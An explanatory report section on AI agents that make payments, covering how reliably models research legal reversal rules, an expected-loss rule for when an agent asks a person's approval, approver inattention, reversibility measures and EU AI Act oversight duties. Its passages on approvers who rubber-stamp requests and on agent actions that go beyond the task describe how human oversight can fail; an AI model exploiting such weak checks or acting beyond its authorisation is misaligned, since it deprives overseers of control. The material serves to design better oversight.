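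### How well do language models find and apply legal rules?

An agent could do the legal research itself. *Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 413 US law questions written by practising attorneys. An answer counted as correct only if it met every requirement in the attorneys' marking scheme and its citations were valid. The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered 42.9% of the questions correctly with search tools and 8.7% without them.

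Newer models do better. Gemini 4 Carbon led the live leaderboard of Vals AI's *Legal Research Bench* (2026) with 55.8% on 5 November 2026. The best score on business and commercial questions was 62.8%. Family law was the hardest area, with an average of 15.9% across all models, which is a concern if agents might one day file divorce applications.

The all-or-nothing marking is harsh, since Claude Opus 4.8 earned 85.4% of the available marks, but it suits questions about reversibility, where one omission can change the result. An agent that gets the window and fee for a payment recall right, but misses that the recipient's bank must agree, has left out the most important fact. Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, found a similar gap on long legal tasks such as reviewing the contracts in a company sale. In November 2026, the leading model met 94.4% of the individual criteria but met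 all of them on only 20.8% of the tasks.

The attorneys wrote their questions to require legal reasoning, so agents probably do better at simple lookups such as the length of the ACH window. But questions that required reconciling several authorities had an average pass rate of 20.4%, compared with 29.9% for the rest. Whether a wire to another country can be reversed is one of these harder questions, since it may involve two legal systems, a payment network's rules and a bank contract.

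This kind of research is also too slow to repeat for every payment. Gemini 4 Carbon took about 52 minutes and cost $8.74 per question. Muse Spark 1.3 Max scored almost as well in about five minutes for 59 cents. With either model, a company would do better to research each rule once and store the answer.

A wrong answer would do less damage if the model reported low confidence in it. A model is well calibrated if it is right about 70% of the time when it reports 70% confidence. Michael, BenShushan and Bien (2026) found in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* that models were overconfident on average, and more so on hard tasks.

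An agent looking for a right of reversal also has to recognise when there isn't one. Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?*, used 5,314 multiple-choice questions about what US courts had decided. In 1,670 of them he replaced the correct answer with another wrong one, and he gave the models the option of choosing "none". Six generative models still picked a wrong answer on 38% to 86% of those questions. He ran most of the models at their lowest reasoning setting, so leading models that reason for longer might make this mistake less often. A payment agent could similarly find a rule about a different kind of transfer and wrongly rely on it.

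Gemini 3.8 Flash, the most accurate of the six models, chose a wrong answer on 18.4% of the questions. When Demir accepted its answers only if a second model agreed, the figure fell to 9.4%, but the share of questions that a person reviewed unnecessarily rose from 3.0% to 12.7%.

It is hard to say how far any of these results would apply to a particular agent. The review *From Process to Evidence* (2026) found that researchers publish evaluations of legal AI slowly while the tools change quickly, and that each study tests particular tools on particular tasks.

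### The wrong country's rules

*CrossLex* (Yang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a 16-year-old who buys a paid online membership to show that the same facts can have different legal results. In China, the contract's validity may depend on the guardian's approval. In California, the minor may be able to cancel it. In Germany, it may need a legal representative's consent, before or after the purchase. In this example, the jurisdictions differ in who has the power to undo the purchase.

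In tests on Chinese, Californian and German law, GPT-5.6 was right 99.6% of the time when a question named one jurisdiction. When it had to match several conclusions to the right jurisdictions, it got the whole set right only 43.7% of the time. Claude Opus 4.8 got 86.9% of the sets right, so the problem isn't inevitable, but a high score on questions about one jurisdiction doesn't show that a model can distinguish between the laws of several.

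The user may not name a country. Wang and Suresh (2026), in *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, gave seven models 60 short topics, such as unemployment insurance, without mentioning a place. When they told the models to give a single answer, 74.5% of the answers to English prompts assumed US rules. Without that instruction, the models more often compared countries or answered in general terms.

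A permission system could accidentally recreate the worse condition if its form has only a box for "days left to cancel", because the model would have to assume a country to give a number. The form should have a separate box for the jurisdiction, which the agent fills in from the bank details or the contract rather than from the user's language. If those don't establish the jurisdiction, the agent should ask the user.

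### Rules that have changed

Until the end of 2024, a German tenant objecting to a landlord's notice on grounds of hardship had to do so in writing, with a signature. Since January 2025, an email has been enough. An agent relying on the old rule would tell a tenant who had emailed in time that the objection was invalid.

Prior, Schultz and Grabmair (2026), in *Asking For An Old Friend*, built 115 questions from legal amendments that postdated the training data of ChatGPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7. Without web search, the models reached the right outcome in 40% and 24% of cases, respectively, and their reasoning was never fully correct. In most cases they confidently applied the old rule. Web search raised the rates of correct outcomes to 47% and 63%.

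Searching a database of statutes by date worked much better. The system took the date of the events from the question, removed every version of the law that was not in force then, and gave the model what remained. This raised correct outcomes to between 83% and 87%. Even with the right text, the reasoning was fully correct in only about half the cases. Both models are old by now, but every model's training data ends at some date and leaves out any law made after it.

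A model may also apply an old rule when it could have learned the new one. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (John, Singh and Panachakel, 2026) tested three AI services on 60 anonymised Indian contract disputes adapted from real cases. Ten of these concerned recent changes in the law, particularly a 2018 amendment that made courts more likely to order someone to perform a contract rather than pay damages. Accuracy on those ten was only 50% to 70%. John and colleagues suspect that the many older judgments in the training data outweighed the amendment, though they couldn't inspect the models to check.

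Meta AI, the weakest of the three, gave a wrong verdict with a confidence of at least nine out of ten in 31.7% of the 60 cases, compared with 6.7% for ChatGPT. Each service was prompted to act as a senior judge and reach a definite verdict, which may have made all three sound surer than usual.

### A right that nobody can collect on

Legal benchmarks mostly test whether a model can state the law, so a model could answer every question correctly and still be unable to estimate how often people get their money back.

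The early Korean scheme shows how large the difference can be. Under the 2021 rules, according to Asia Business Daily, KDIC excluded transfers to accounts with certain payment apps because it couldn't verify who the recipient was. The sender of an excluded transfer might have as good a legal claim as any other sender, but wouldn't know whom to pursue.

An agent should therefore estimate the chance that the company has a right to the money and the chance of collecting if it does, then multiply them to get *r*. If the chances are 95% and 40% for the $10,000 wire, *r* is 0.38 and the expected loss is about $63. An agent that used the 95% as *r* would calculate about $7, one-ninth of that. Better legal research would make the error worse, because it would make the agent more confident that the company has the right without giving it any information about the recipient.

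### Declared terms, expert tables and model judgement

The institution that controls a reversal could publish its terms in machine-readable form. A bank's entry for wire transfers might state when the recall window opens and closes, which mistakes qualify, who must agree, what a recall costs and when the terms took effect. An agent could then check the deadline without interpreting a long contract.

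Parts of such a system exist. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) describes LegalRuleML, a format for legal rules that distinguishes when a rule is in force, when it has effect and when it applies. The paper itself uses a much simpler dated list of which document replaced which. Even with that list, an agent could tell that last year's refund policy was no longer in force.

KDIC already publishes outcomes for mistaken transfers. Its open dataset *Status of error remittance return support by amount section* (2026) reports the numbers of eligible applications and returns for each size of transfer, and the ratio of returns to applications is close to *r*. A second KDIC dataset compares the refund with the original payment, which indicates *c*, and is meant to help people predict what they might recover. A third KDIC dataset separates voluntary returns from court payment orders and includes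 the average number of days each took.

An institution knows its own terms best, but it has little control over what happens elsewhere. A bank can promise to send a recall within an hour, but it can't promise that another bank will agree to it. A shop might also exaggerate how easy its refunds are so that agents will be more willing to buy from it. Even accurate terms won't show that the shop is about to go bankrupt.

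Tables written by experts, such as POLAR's rules and the Reversibility Classes, can cover institutions that publish nothing. They are fast, and anyone can inspect them. But experts disagree, and tables go out of date. *NitiBench+* (2026), a benchmark of Thai legal questions, reports that 2.3% of the citations in an earlier version were outdated after two years. At that rate, a table of 200 rules would contain four or five outdated ones after two years, and finding them would require checking every rule.

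Model judgement covers the most cases, since a model can read an unfamiliar supplier's contract in seconds. How the company asks matters. In one baseline that Kang and colleagues describe, the model must reply with a single word, "reversible" or "irreversible", so it can't report a 40% chance of reversal or a five-day window. It would be better to ask for the jurisdiction, the rule, its date, the deadline and the people who must agree, with a quotation to support each answer. A second model could then check the quotations.

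An agent should take deadlines and fees from the institution, general law from an expert table, and *r* from recorded outcomes. A model can fill the remaining gaps, as long as the system marks those answers as guesses.

### Drills and recorded outcomes

A company can test some reversals. It could wire $1 to its own account at another bank and ask for it back, or order a box of paper and return it. The test would show how long the reversal takes, what it costs, and whether the agent's credentials can request it. A test could also disprove a claim that a reversal always works, as the Git test by Waghmare and Sufi did.

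Drills are much less useful for estimating *r*, because the company will readily return its own money. They are also unsuitable for a real registry or court, where a practice filing would mislead people, so the company has to learn from genuine mistakes there. Its record of each mistake should include the predicted *r*, the kind of mistake, the delay before anyone noticed, what was recovered and what the attempt cost. The company should also record mistakes that nobody tried to reverse, because if staff pursue only the promising cases, the success rate will be higher than the true chance of getting a payment back.

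The company can then compare its predictions with the results. Of the payments with a predicted *r* of 40%, about 40% should have come back. This check takes more cases than most companies have. If three out of five mistaken wires came back, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 15% to 95%. If 20 out of 50 came back, the range narrows to between 26% and 55%, which puts the expected loss on the $10,000 wire between about $46 and $75.

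At a 1% error rate, a company would make about 50 mistakes in 5,000 payments. A company that pays 100 invoices a day would reach that number in 50 working days, while one that pays 100 a month would need more than four years. Small companies would therefore have to rely on pooled figures from their banks or from a body like KDIC.

The three sources also need different tests. Drills can check an institution's declared terms. A second expert can rate the entries in an expert table without seeing the first ratings, and someone can compare each entry with current law on a fixed schedule. A model should be tested on questions with known answers, including some that omit the country, some where the law has recently changed, and some where no right of reversal exists.

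### When the answer is unknown

An agent that can't estimate *r* before a payment should assume it is zero. The formula then reduces to *p*(*L* + *h*), or $100 for the payment in the example. With the wire's other inputs, a seemingly neutral estimate of 50% would give an expected loss of $51, making a payment method that nobody had researched look safer than the wire.

If the agent knows that *r* is between zero and 0.4, it can report the range from $61 to $100. Some missing facts are easier to find out than to estimate. If the agent doesn't know the country, for example, it can usually find out by asking the user one question. When *h* is unknown, as with an accusation against a named person, no value of *r* can make up for it, and the agent should report that it has no estimate.

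The agent should treat an unfamiliar payment as final when deciding whether to send it. If the payment goes to the wrong place, the agent should then treat it as recoverable, because assuming that *r* is zero would discourage the company from asking for its money back.

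## What should an agent be allowed to do alone, given such an estimate?

An agent's owner can use the expected unrecovered loss, *U*, to decide which payments need a person's approval. The owner also needs *q*, the share of mistakes that the approver would catch, and *a*, the cost of asking, including the approver's time and any harm from the delay.

If the agent pays without asking, the company expects to lose *U*. If it asks first, the approver stops some of the mistakes and the expected loss falls to (1 − *q*)*U*, but the company also pays *a*. Asking is cheaper when (1 − *q*)*U* + *a* is less than *U*, which simplifies to:

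*qU* > *a*

Suppose the approver catches half of all mistakes and each request costs $10. The rule gives these results for the $10,000 payments in the earlier example:

| Method | *U* | *qU* | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card | $10.45 | $5.23 | Act alone |
| Wire | $60.80 | $30.40 | Ask |
| Blockchain transfer | $96.00 | $48.00 | Ask |

With these inputs, the agent should ask whenever *U* exceeds $20. For wires, that means any payment above $3,200. The agent should also ask before paying by card if its most likely mistake is ordering the wrong thing, since the card's *U* is then about $90.

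Research on when software should hand over a decision uses the same reasoning. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) describes a system that defers to an expert when its own expected loss exceeds the expert's expected loss plus a penalty for asking. *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (2026) applies a similar threshold to a robot that must diagnose its own failure. If the penalty for asking is one unit, the robot should ask whenever its diagnosis is less than 82% likely to be right. At six units the threshold falls to 24%, and at ten the robot should never ask.

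The cost of asking should include the cost of payments that the approver wrongly refuses. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, people who reviewed every action in a simulated day of agent actions blocked about 6% of those the task required. At that rate, if a wrongly refused payment costs $50 to sort out, wrong refusals add about $3 to *a*.

### When the approver isn't paying attention

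In the same experiment, people who reviewed every action blocked 59.6% of those that went beyond the task, which gives a rough value for *q*. Twelve of 34 people wrongly approved permanently deleting an old timesheet, the same number that wrongly approved buying $12 of travel insurance. Neither mistake would have done much damage, but the result is a reason not to assume that people look harder at permanent actions.

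The testers in Anthropic's experiment did much worse, refusing about 5% of dangerous commands after 50 or more prompts. If *q* is 5%, *qU* for the blockchain transfer is only $4.80, so asking costs more than it saves. The company still expects to lose $96 on the payment, so this result means only that the approver isn't worth the money, not that the payment is safe.

An inattentive approver does the most harm when the company is unlikely to recover the payment. If the approver misses a duplicate card charge, the company still has a 90% chance of getting its money back. With the blockchain transfer, the chance is 5%, so the approver was almost the only protection. For such a transfer, the company should find a better check than an inattentive approver, send less money at a time or forbid the payment. It should forbid any payment that is worth less to it than *U*.

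The rule also takes *q* as fixed, but extra prompts tire the approver. Suppose a company asks about 20 wires a day, each for $10,000, and its approver catches half the mistakes. The prompts save $608 a day and cost $200, for a net gain of $408. The company then starts asking about another 80 wires a day, each for $4,000 and with a *U* of $24.80. Each new prompt seems worthwhile because it would save $12.40 and cost $10. But if the extra work reduces *q* to 0.3 for all 100 wires, the prompts save $960 a day and cost $1,000, for a net loss of $40.

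*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) found in a simulation that asking reviewers about every action let more dangerous actions through than asking selectively. The simulation assumes that reviewers tire after a certain number of requests, so it does not measure how quickly real people tire.

Better approval prompts can raise *q*. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) links 31 of 290 reports about agents and files to prompts that showed a command but not its effect. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), giving reviewers the relevant evidence accounted for most of the reduction in unsafe approvals. Summarising the consequence seemed to help further and made decisions faster, though the size of that benefit was uncertain. A confident but wrong summary could mislead reviewers, so they need to be able to check the evidence behind it.

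For the supplier's invoice, a useful prompt would show the invoice beside the payee's name, the amount and the deadline for cancelling. The approval should cover only that payment. UT Austin's *Authorization you build*, a lecture on agent permissions, recommends tying each approval to the exact action. In its example, the approval expires after 15 minutes and becomes invalid if any detail changes.

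A company can estimate *q* by planting known errors, as *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests. It might add 20 false invoices to a month's requests and separately block their payment. If the approver caught 12, the estimate would be 60%, although the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 81%. Approvals alone would tell the company much less, because someone who has approved 200 wires in a row may not have read any of them. Salerno and colleagues also warn that repeatedly clicking "allow" doesn't show that a user wants the system to make the same choice automatically.

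### The value of waiting for information

Sometimes the company would do better to wait for more information than to ask someone who knows no more than the agent. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher analyzed the value of waiting in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), using the example of land that could be preserved or developed. An owner who preserves the land this year can still develop it next year, but one who develops it can't bring the wilderness back. If the owner expects to learn more about what the land is worth, preserving it has extra value because the owner can still act on what they learn. Henry's *Option Values in the Economics of Irreplaceable Assets* (1974) developed the same idea.

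The OECD calls this extra value "quasi-option value" and defines it as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. This value doesn't depend on the owner disliking risk. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* describes the same situation in business, where a company usually can't recover what it has invested but can often wait for news about prices and costs before investing.

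Suppose an agent buys materials for a small building firm. A client will confirm or cancel a job tomorrow, with an 80% chance of confirming. The job needs $10,000 of custom-cut steel, which the supplier won't take back. If the job goes ahead, the firm will earn $3,000 by buying the steel today, or $2,800 by buying it tomorrow and paying for faster delivery.

| Choice | Client confirms (80%) | Client cancels (20%) | Expected result |
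|---|---|---|---|
| Buy today | $3,000 gain | $10,000 loss | $400 gain |
| Wait until tomorrow | $2,800 gain | Nothing | $2,240 gain |

Waiting is worth $1,840 more than buying today, although buying today looks acceptable because its expected result is positive. Waiting's advantage depends on the purchase being irreversible. If the supplier would take the steel back for $500, buying today would be worth $2,300, slightly more than waiting.

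It also depends on the firm learning something while it waits. If the client weren't going to decide until next week and the firm had to buy by tomorrow, waiting a day would only add the delivery cost. Similarly, if a manager approves the purchase five hours later without calling the client, the approval gate has only added a delay. The agent should therefore ask for the missing fact, in this case whether the client has confirmed, rather than just for permission.

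Waiting can be irreversible. If the supplier will certainly sell the steel to someone else tonight, waiting earns nothing and the firm should buy today. If the steel might still be there tomorrow, waiting is better as long as the chance that it will be is above 18% ($400 divided by $2,240). Waiting past a legal deadline is like waiting when the steel is certain to be sold, because the claim is gone the next day.

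*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which proposes rules for automating software security, compares the time available for a decision with the time a competent person needs to review it. If there isn't enough time, nobody can approve each action separately, so the company has to decide in advance whether the agent may act alone within set limits or not at all.

*The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that the economic result holds more widely than economists had generally recognised, but fails for people who are very unwilling to shift spending from one period to another. This exception matters more for lifetime savings or climate policy than for a one-day delay in buying steel.

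### Making an action easier to reverse

The company can also change the action so that a mistake costs less. Each of these methods has a price:

| Method | How it helps | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Draft | A person can correct the payment before it leaves | Someone has to review and send it |
| Delayed sending | The company can cancel until the bank accepts the order | Payments arrive later, and someone has to check them in time |
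| Escrow | A third party holds the money until the buyer confirms delivery | A fee, and the seller has to agree |
| Card authorisation without capture | The merchant can release the money without a refund | The hold uses up credit and eventually expires |
| Small test payment | The supplier confirms receipt before the agent sends the rest | A second fee, a phone call and a delay |
| Cumulative limit | The agent can lose only so much before it must stop | Correct payments stop too once it reaches the limit |
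| Named recovery contact | The company can request a recall sooner | Someone has to keep the details current |

Delaying wires can greatly reduce the expected loss. Suppose the company schedules its wires for the next morning and checks the list every afternoon. If the check catches three quarters of the mistakes while cancellation is still free, the expected loss on a $10,000 wire falls from $60.80 to $15.20. At the earlier values of *q* and *a*, the agent could then send the wire without a separate approval. But the afternoon check also takes time, and it would catch fewer mistakes if the reviewer had 300 wires to read.

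Escrow is harder to justify for routine payments. A 1% fee on $10,000 would be $100, more than the whole expected loss on an ordinary wire. Escrow might be worth the fee for a first purchase from an unfamiliar seller, where a 5% chance of a mistake would raise the wire's expected loss to $304.

A recovery contact is cheaper. In the earlier example, the chance of recovering a wire halved every three and a half days, so losing a day looking for the right telephone number adds about $7 to the expected loss on each wire. The contact should be a named person with authority to request a recall, and someone should cover for them during holidays.

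Test payments can catch errors that other checks miss. *Authorizing AI Agents on Payment Rails That Don't Forgive* gives the example of an agent that sends a digital currency to the right address on the wrong blockchain. The amount is normal, the address is on the approved list, and a simulation correctly predicts that the transfer will succeed. But the recipient can't use the money there. A small test transfer would have revealed the problem if the agent had waited for the recipient to confirm the payment through a separate channel.

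The supplier's confirmation matters more than the test payment. If the office manager's agent had sent $1 to the wrong company, the bank would have reported success, and only the supplier named on the invoice could have said that the dollar never arrived. Even a confirmed test wouldn't catch a duplicate invoice or an inflated amount.

*Parallax* (2026) proposes saving a copy of a file before the agent overwrites or deletes it. This works within the owner's systems but not for emails or actions in outside services, so the paper recommends human approval for outside actions that nobody can reverse.

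### Reversibility as part of payment authorisation

*Authorizing AI Agents on Payment Rails That Don't Forgive* proposes that payment authorisation should explicitly consider reversibility. Existing checks cover whether the agent may make a payment, whether it has access and whether the transaction will go through, and the proposal adds a check on whether the company could recover from a mistake at an acceptable cost and speed. The harder recovery would be, the more evidence the agent would need before paying.

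The proposal also recommends "Progressive Commitment", in which the agent takes a small or reversible step, learns from the result and then commits more. If the result is unclear, the agent stops. This resembles waiting for information, except that the agent acts to obtain it.

A weakness of the proposal is that it ranks card payments as highly reversible without distinguishing a merchant's mistake from an agent's. It also lets the company decide how much confidence to require. The expected-loss rule can set that level, but the result depends on how accurate the estimates are.

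Other schemes combine reversibility with severity in a fixed set of tiers. UT Austin's lecture uses five:

| Tier | Example | Usual control |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | Read a log | Automatic |
| Local and reversible | Edit a private copy | Automatic, with a record of the changes |
| Shared and reversible | Propose a code change | Notify people |
| External and consequential | Send an email or publish grades | A person approves the exact action |
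| Irreversible or destructive | Delete data | Two people approve, or someone uses an emergency procedure |

In *Runtime Control for AI Agents* (2026), the same uncertainty might lead only to monitoring if the action is reversible, but require a person's decision if it isn't. The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026) recommends a register of consequential actions that records why each one matters, whether it is reversible, who must approve it and where to send problems. It also suggests spending caps and stricter limits for irreversible actions.

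Tiers are easy to explain and audit, and they work even when nobody has estimated *q* or *U*. But they treat very different payments alike. A $10 wire and a $10,000 wire would both be external and consequential, so both would need approval. Under the expected-loss rule, the agent could send the $10 wire alone because its expected loss is about ten cents. More tiers would help, but *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* warns that very fine classifications become a burden to maintain.

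Tiers probably work best for the outer limits, with the expected-loss rule applied between them. The office manager's company could let the agent read and draft freely, and forbid it to send cryptocurrency. It could allow wires of up to $3,200 to established suppliers, with a daily limit of $10,000, and require approval for everything else. The company would need to recalculate the $3,200 threshold once it had measured its own error and recovery rates.

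### Objections to using reversibility

A reversible action can still do serious damage before anyone reverses it, so Waghmare and Sufi don't use reversibility to replace checks on severity or authority. The expected-loss formula includes severity through *L* and *h*, but it accounts for such damage only if the company estimates them honestly.

A harder problem is that the expected-loss rule can permit a company to harm someone if it would still profit after paying compensation. Suppose publishing a customer's private photograph would earn a company $8,000, and it expects to pay the customer $5,000 in compensation. A company that counted only its own money would publish the photograph. But compensation is meant to repair a wrong, and being able to pay it doesn't give the company the right to commit one. The company should first check whether it has the right to take the action, and apply the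 expected-loss rule only if it does.

Small actions can also add up, as with the mistaken refunds described earlier. The usual reply is that companies already budget for many small losses, such as fraud. *Authorizing AI Agents on Payment Rails That Don't Forgive* argues that an agent's mistakes may not be independent, because one wrong address can affect every later payment.

Suppose an agent sends 100 wires a day, each for $10,000 and with a 1% chance of error. If the errors are independent, the company averages one mistake and a loss of about $6,080 a day. If instead one fault makes all 100 payments wrong on 1% of days, the average loss is the same, but the company loses about $608,000 at once. A budget based on the average would cover the independent errors, but the single large loss could bankrupt the company. The expected-loss rule gives the same result in both cases, so the company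 also needs a cumulative limit. The limit should count payments to new or recently changed accounts separately, since those are more likely to share a mistake.

People may be less careful when they know an action can be undone. A manager who knows that a payment is easy to reverse might write vaguer instructions or stop checking the results, which would increase *p*, the chance of a mistake. In the earlier figures, mistakes would have to become almost six times as common before the card lost its advantage over the wire, but a company should still compare its error rates before and after it gives the agent more freedom.

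A reversal may also leave some people worse off than others. Suppose an AI travel agent books a guesthouse's last room for $120, then cancels for free at the last permitted hour. The traveller loses nothing, but the guesthouse may have turned away another guest. If many agents each reserve five rooms and keep one, each traveller can cancel the extra bookings, but the guesthouse can no longer tell how full it will be.

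The guesthouse agreed to free cancellation, so a traveller who honestly changes plans has done nothing wrong, but deliberately booking five rooms exploits that agreement. A fair permission system would estimate the guesthouse's loss as well as the traveller's, and limit how many overlapping bookings an agent can hold. The traveller has little reason to set this limit, so the booking site or the agent's provider would probably have to do it.

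### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act has the most direct rules on human oversight of AI, but they cover only systems the Act classes as high-risk, including many used for hiring, credit scoring and law enforcement. An agent that pays a company's ordinary invoices usually wouldn't be classed as high-risk, so the Act wouldn't require the office manager to approve each payment.

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires oversight of high-risk systems to match their risks, autonomy and context. The people responsible must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, stop it safely, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on that output. An approver who accepts everything without reading it would be poorly suited to these duties, though the article sets no minimum value for *q*.

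Article 14 doesn't generally require a person to approve every action. But for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces at a distance, at least two competent people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Some law enforcement and border uses are exempt from this rule.

These oversight duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved their start to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring. For AI covered by the product safety laws in Annex I, they start on 2 August 2028. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are generally exempt until their design changes significantly. High-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

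Article 14 mentions reversal once, where it requires that people be able to "override or reverse the output". Reversing an output may not reverse its effects. For example, a manager may be able to overturn a system's rejection of a job applicant, but the employer may have already hired someone else. The article contains no test requiring more oversight as effects become harder to undo, although a company could reasonably treat irreversibility as part of the risk.

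The Act uses reversibility more explicitly in its rules for which systems count as high-risk. Article 7 lists the factors the Commission must consider before adding a use to Annex III, including how easily someone can correct or reverse the outcome. Outcomes that harm health, safety or fundamental rights never count as easily reversible. The Commission must also consider whether EU law offers effective redress other than claims for damages. An employer therefore couldn't argue that an unfair rejection is easily reversible just because the applicant could later sue for money.
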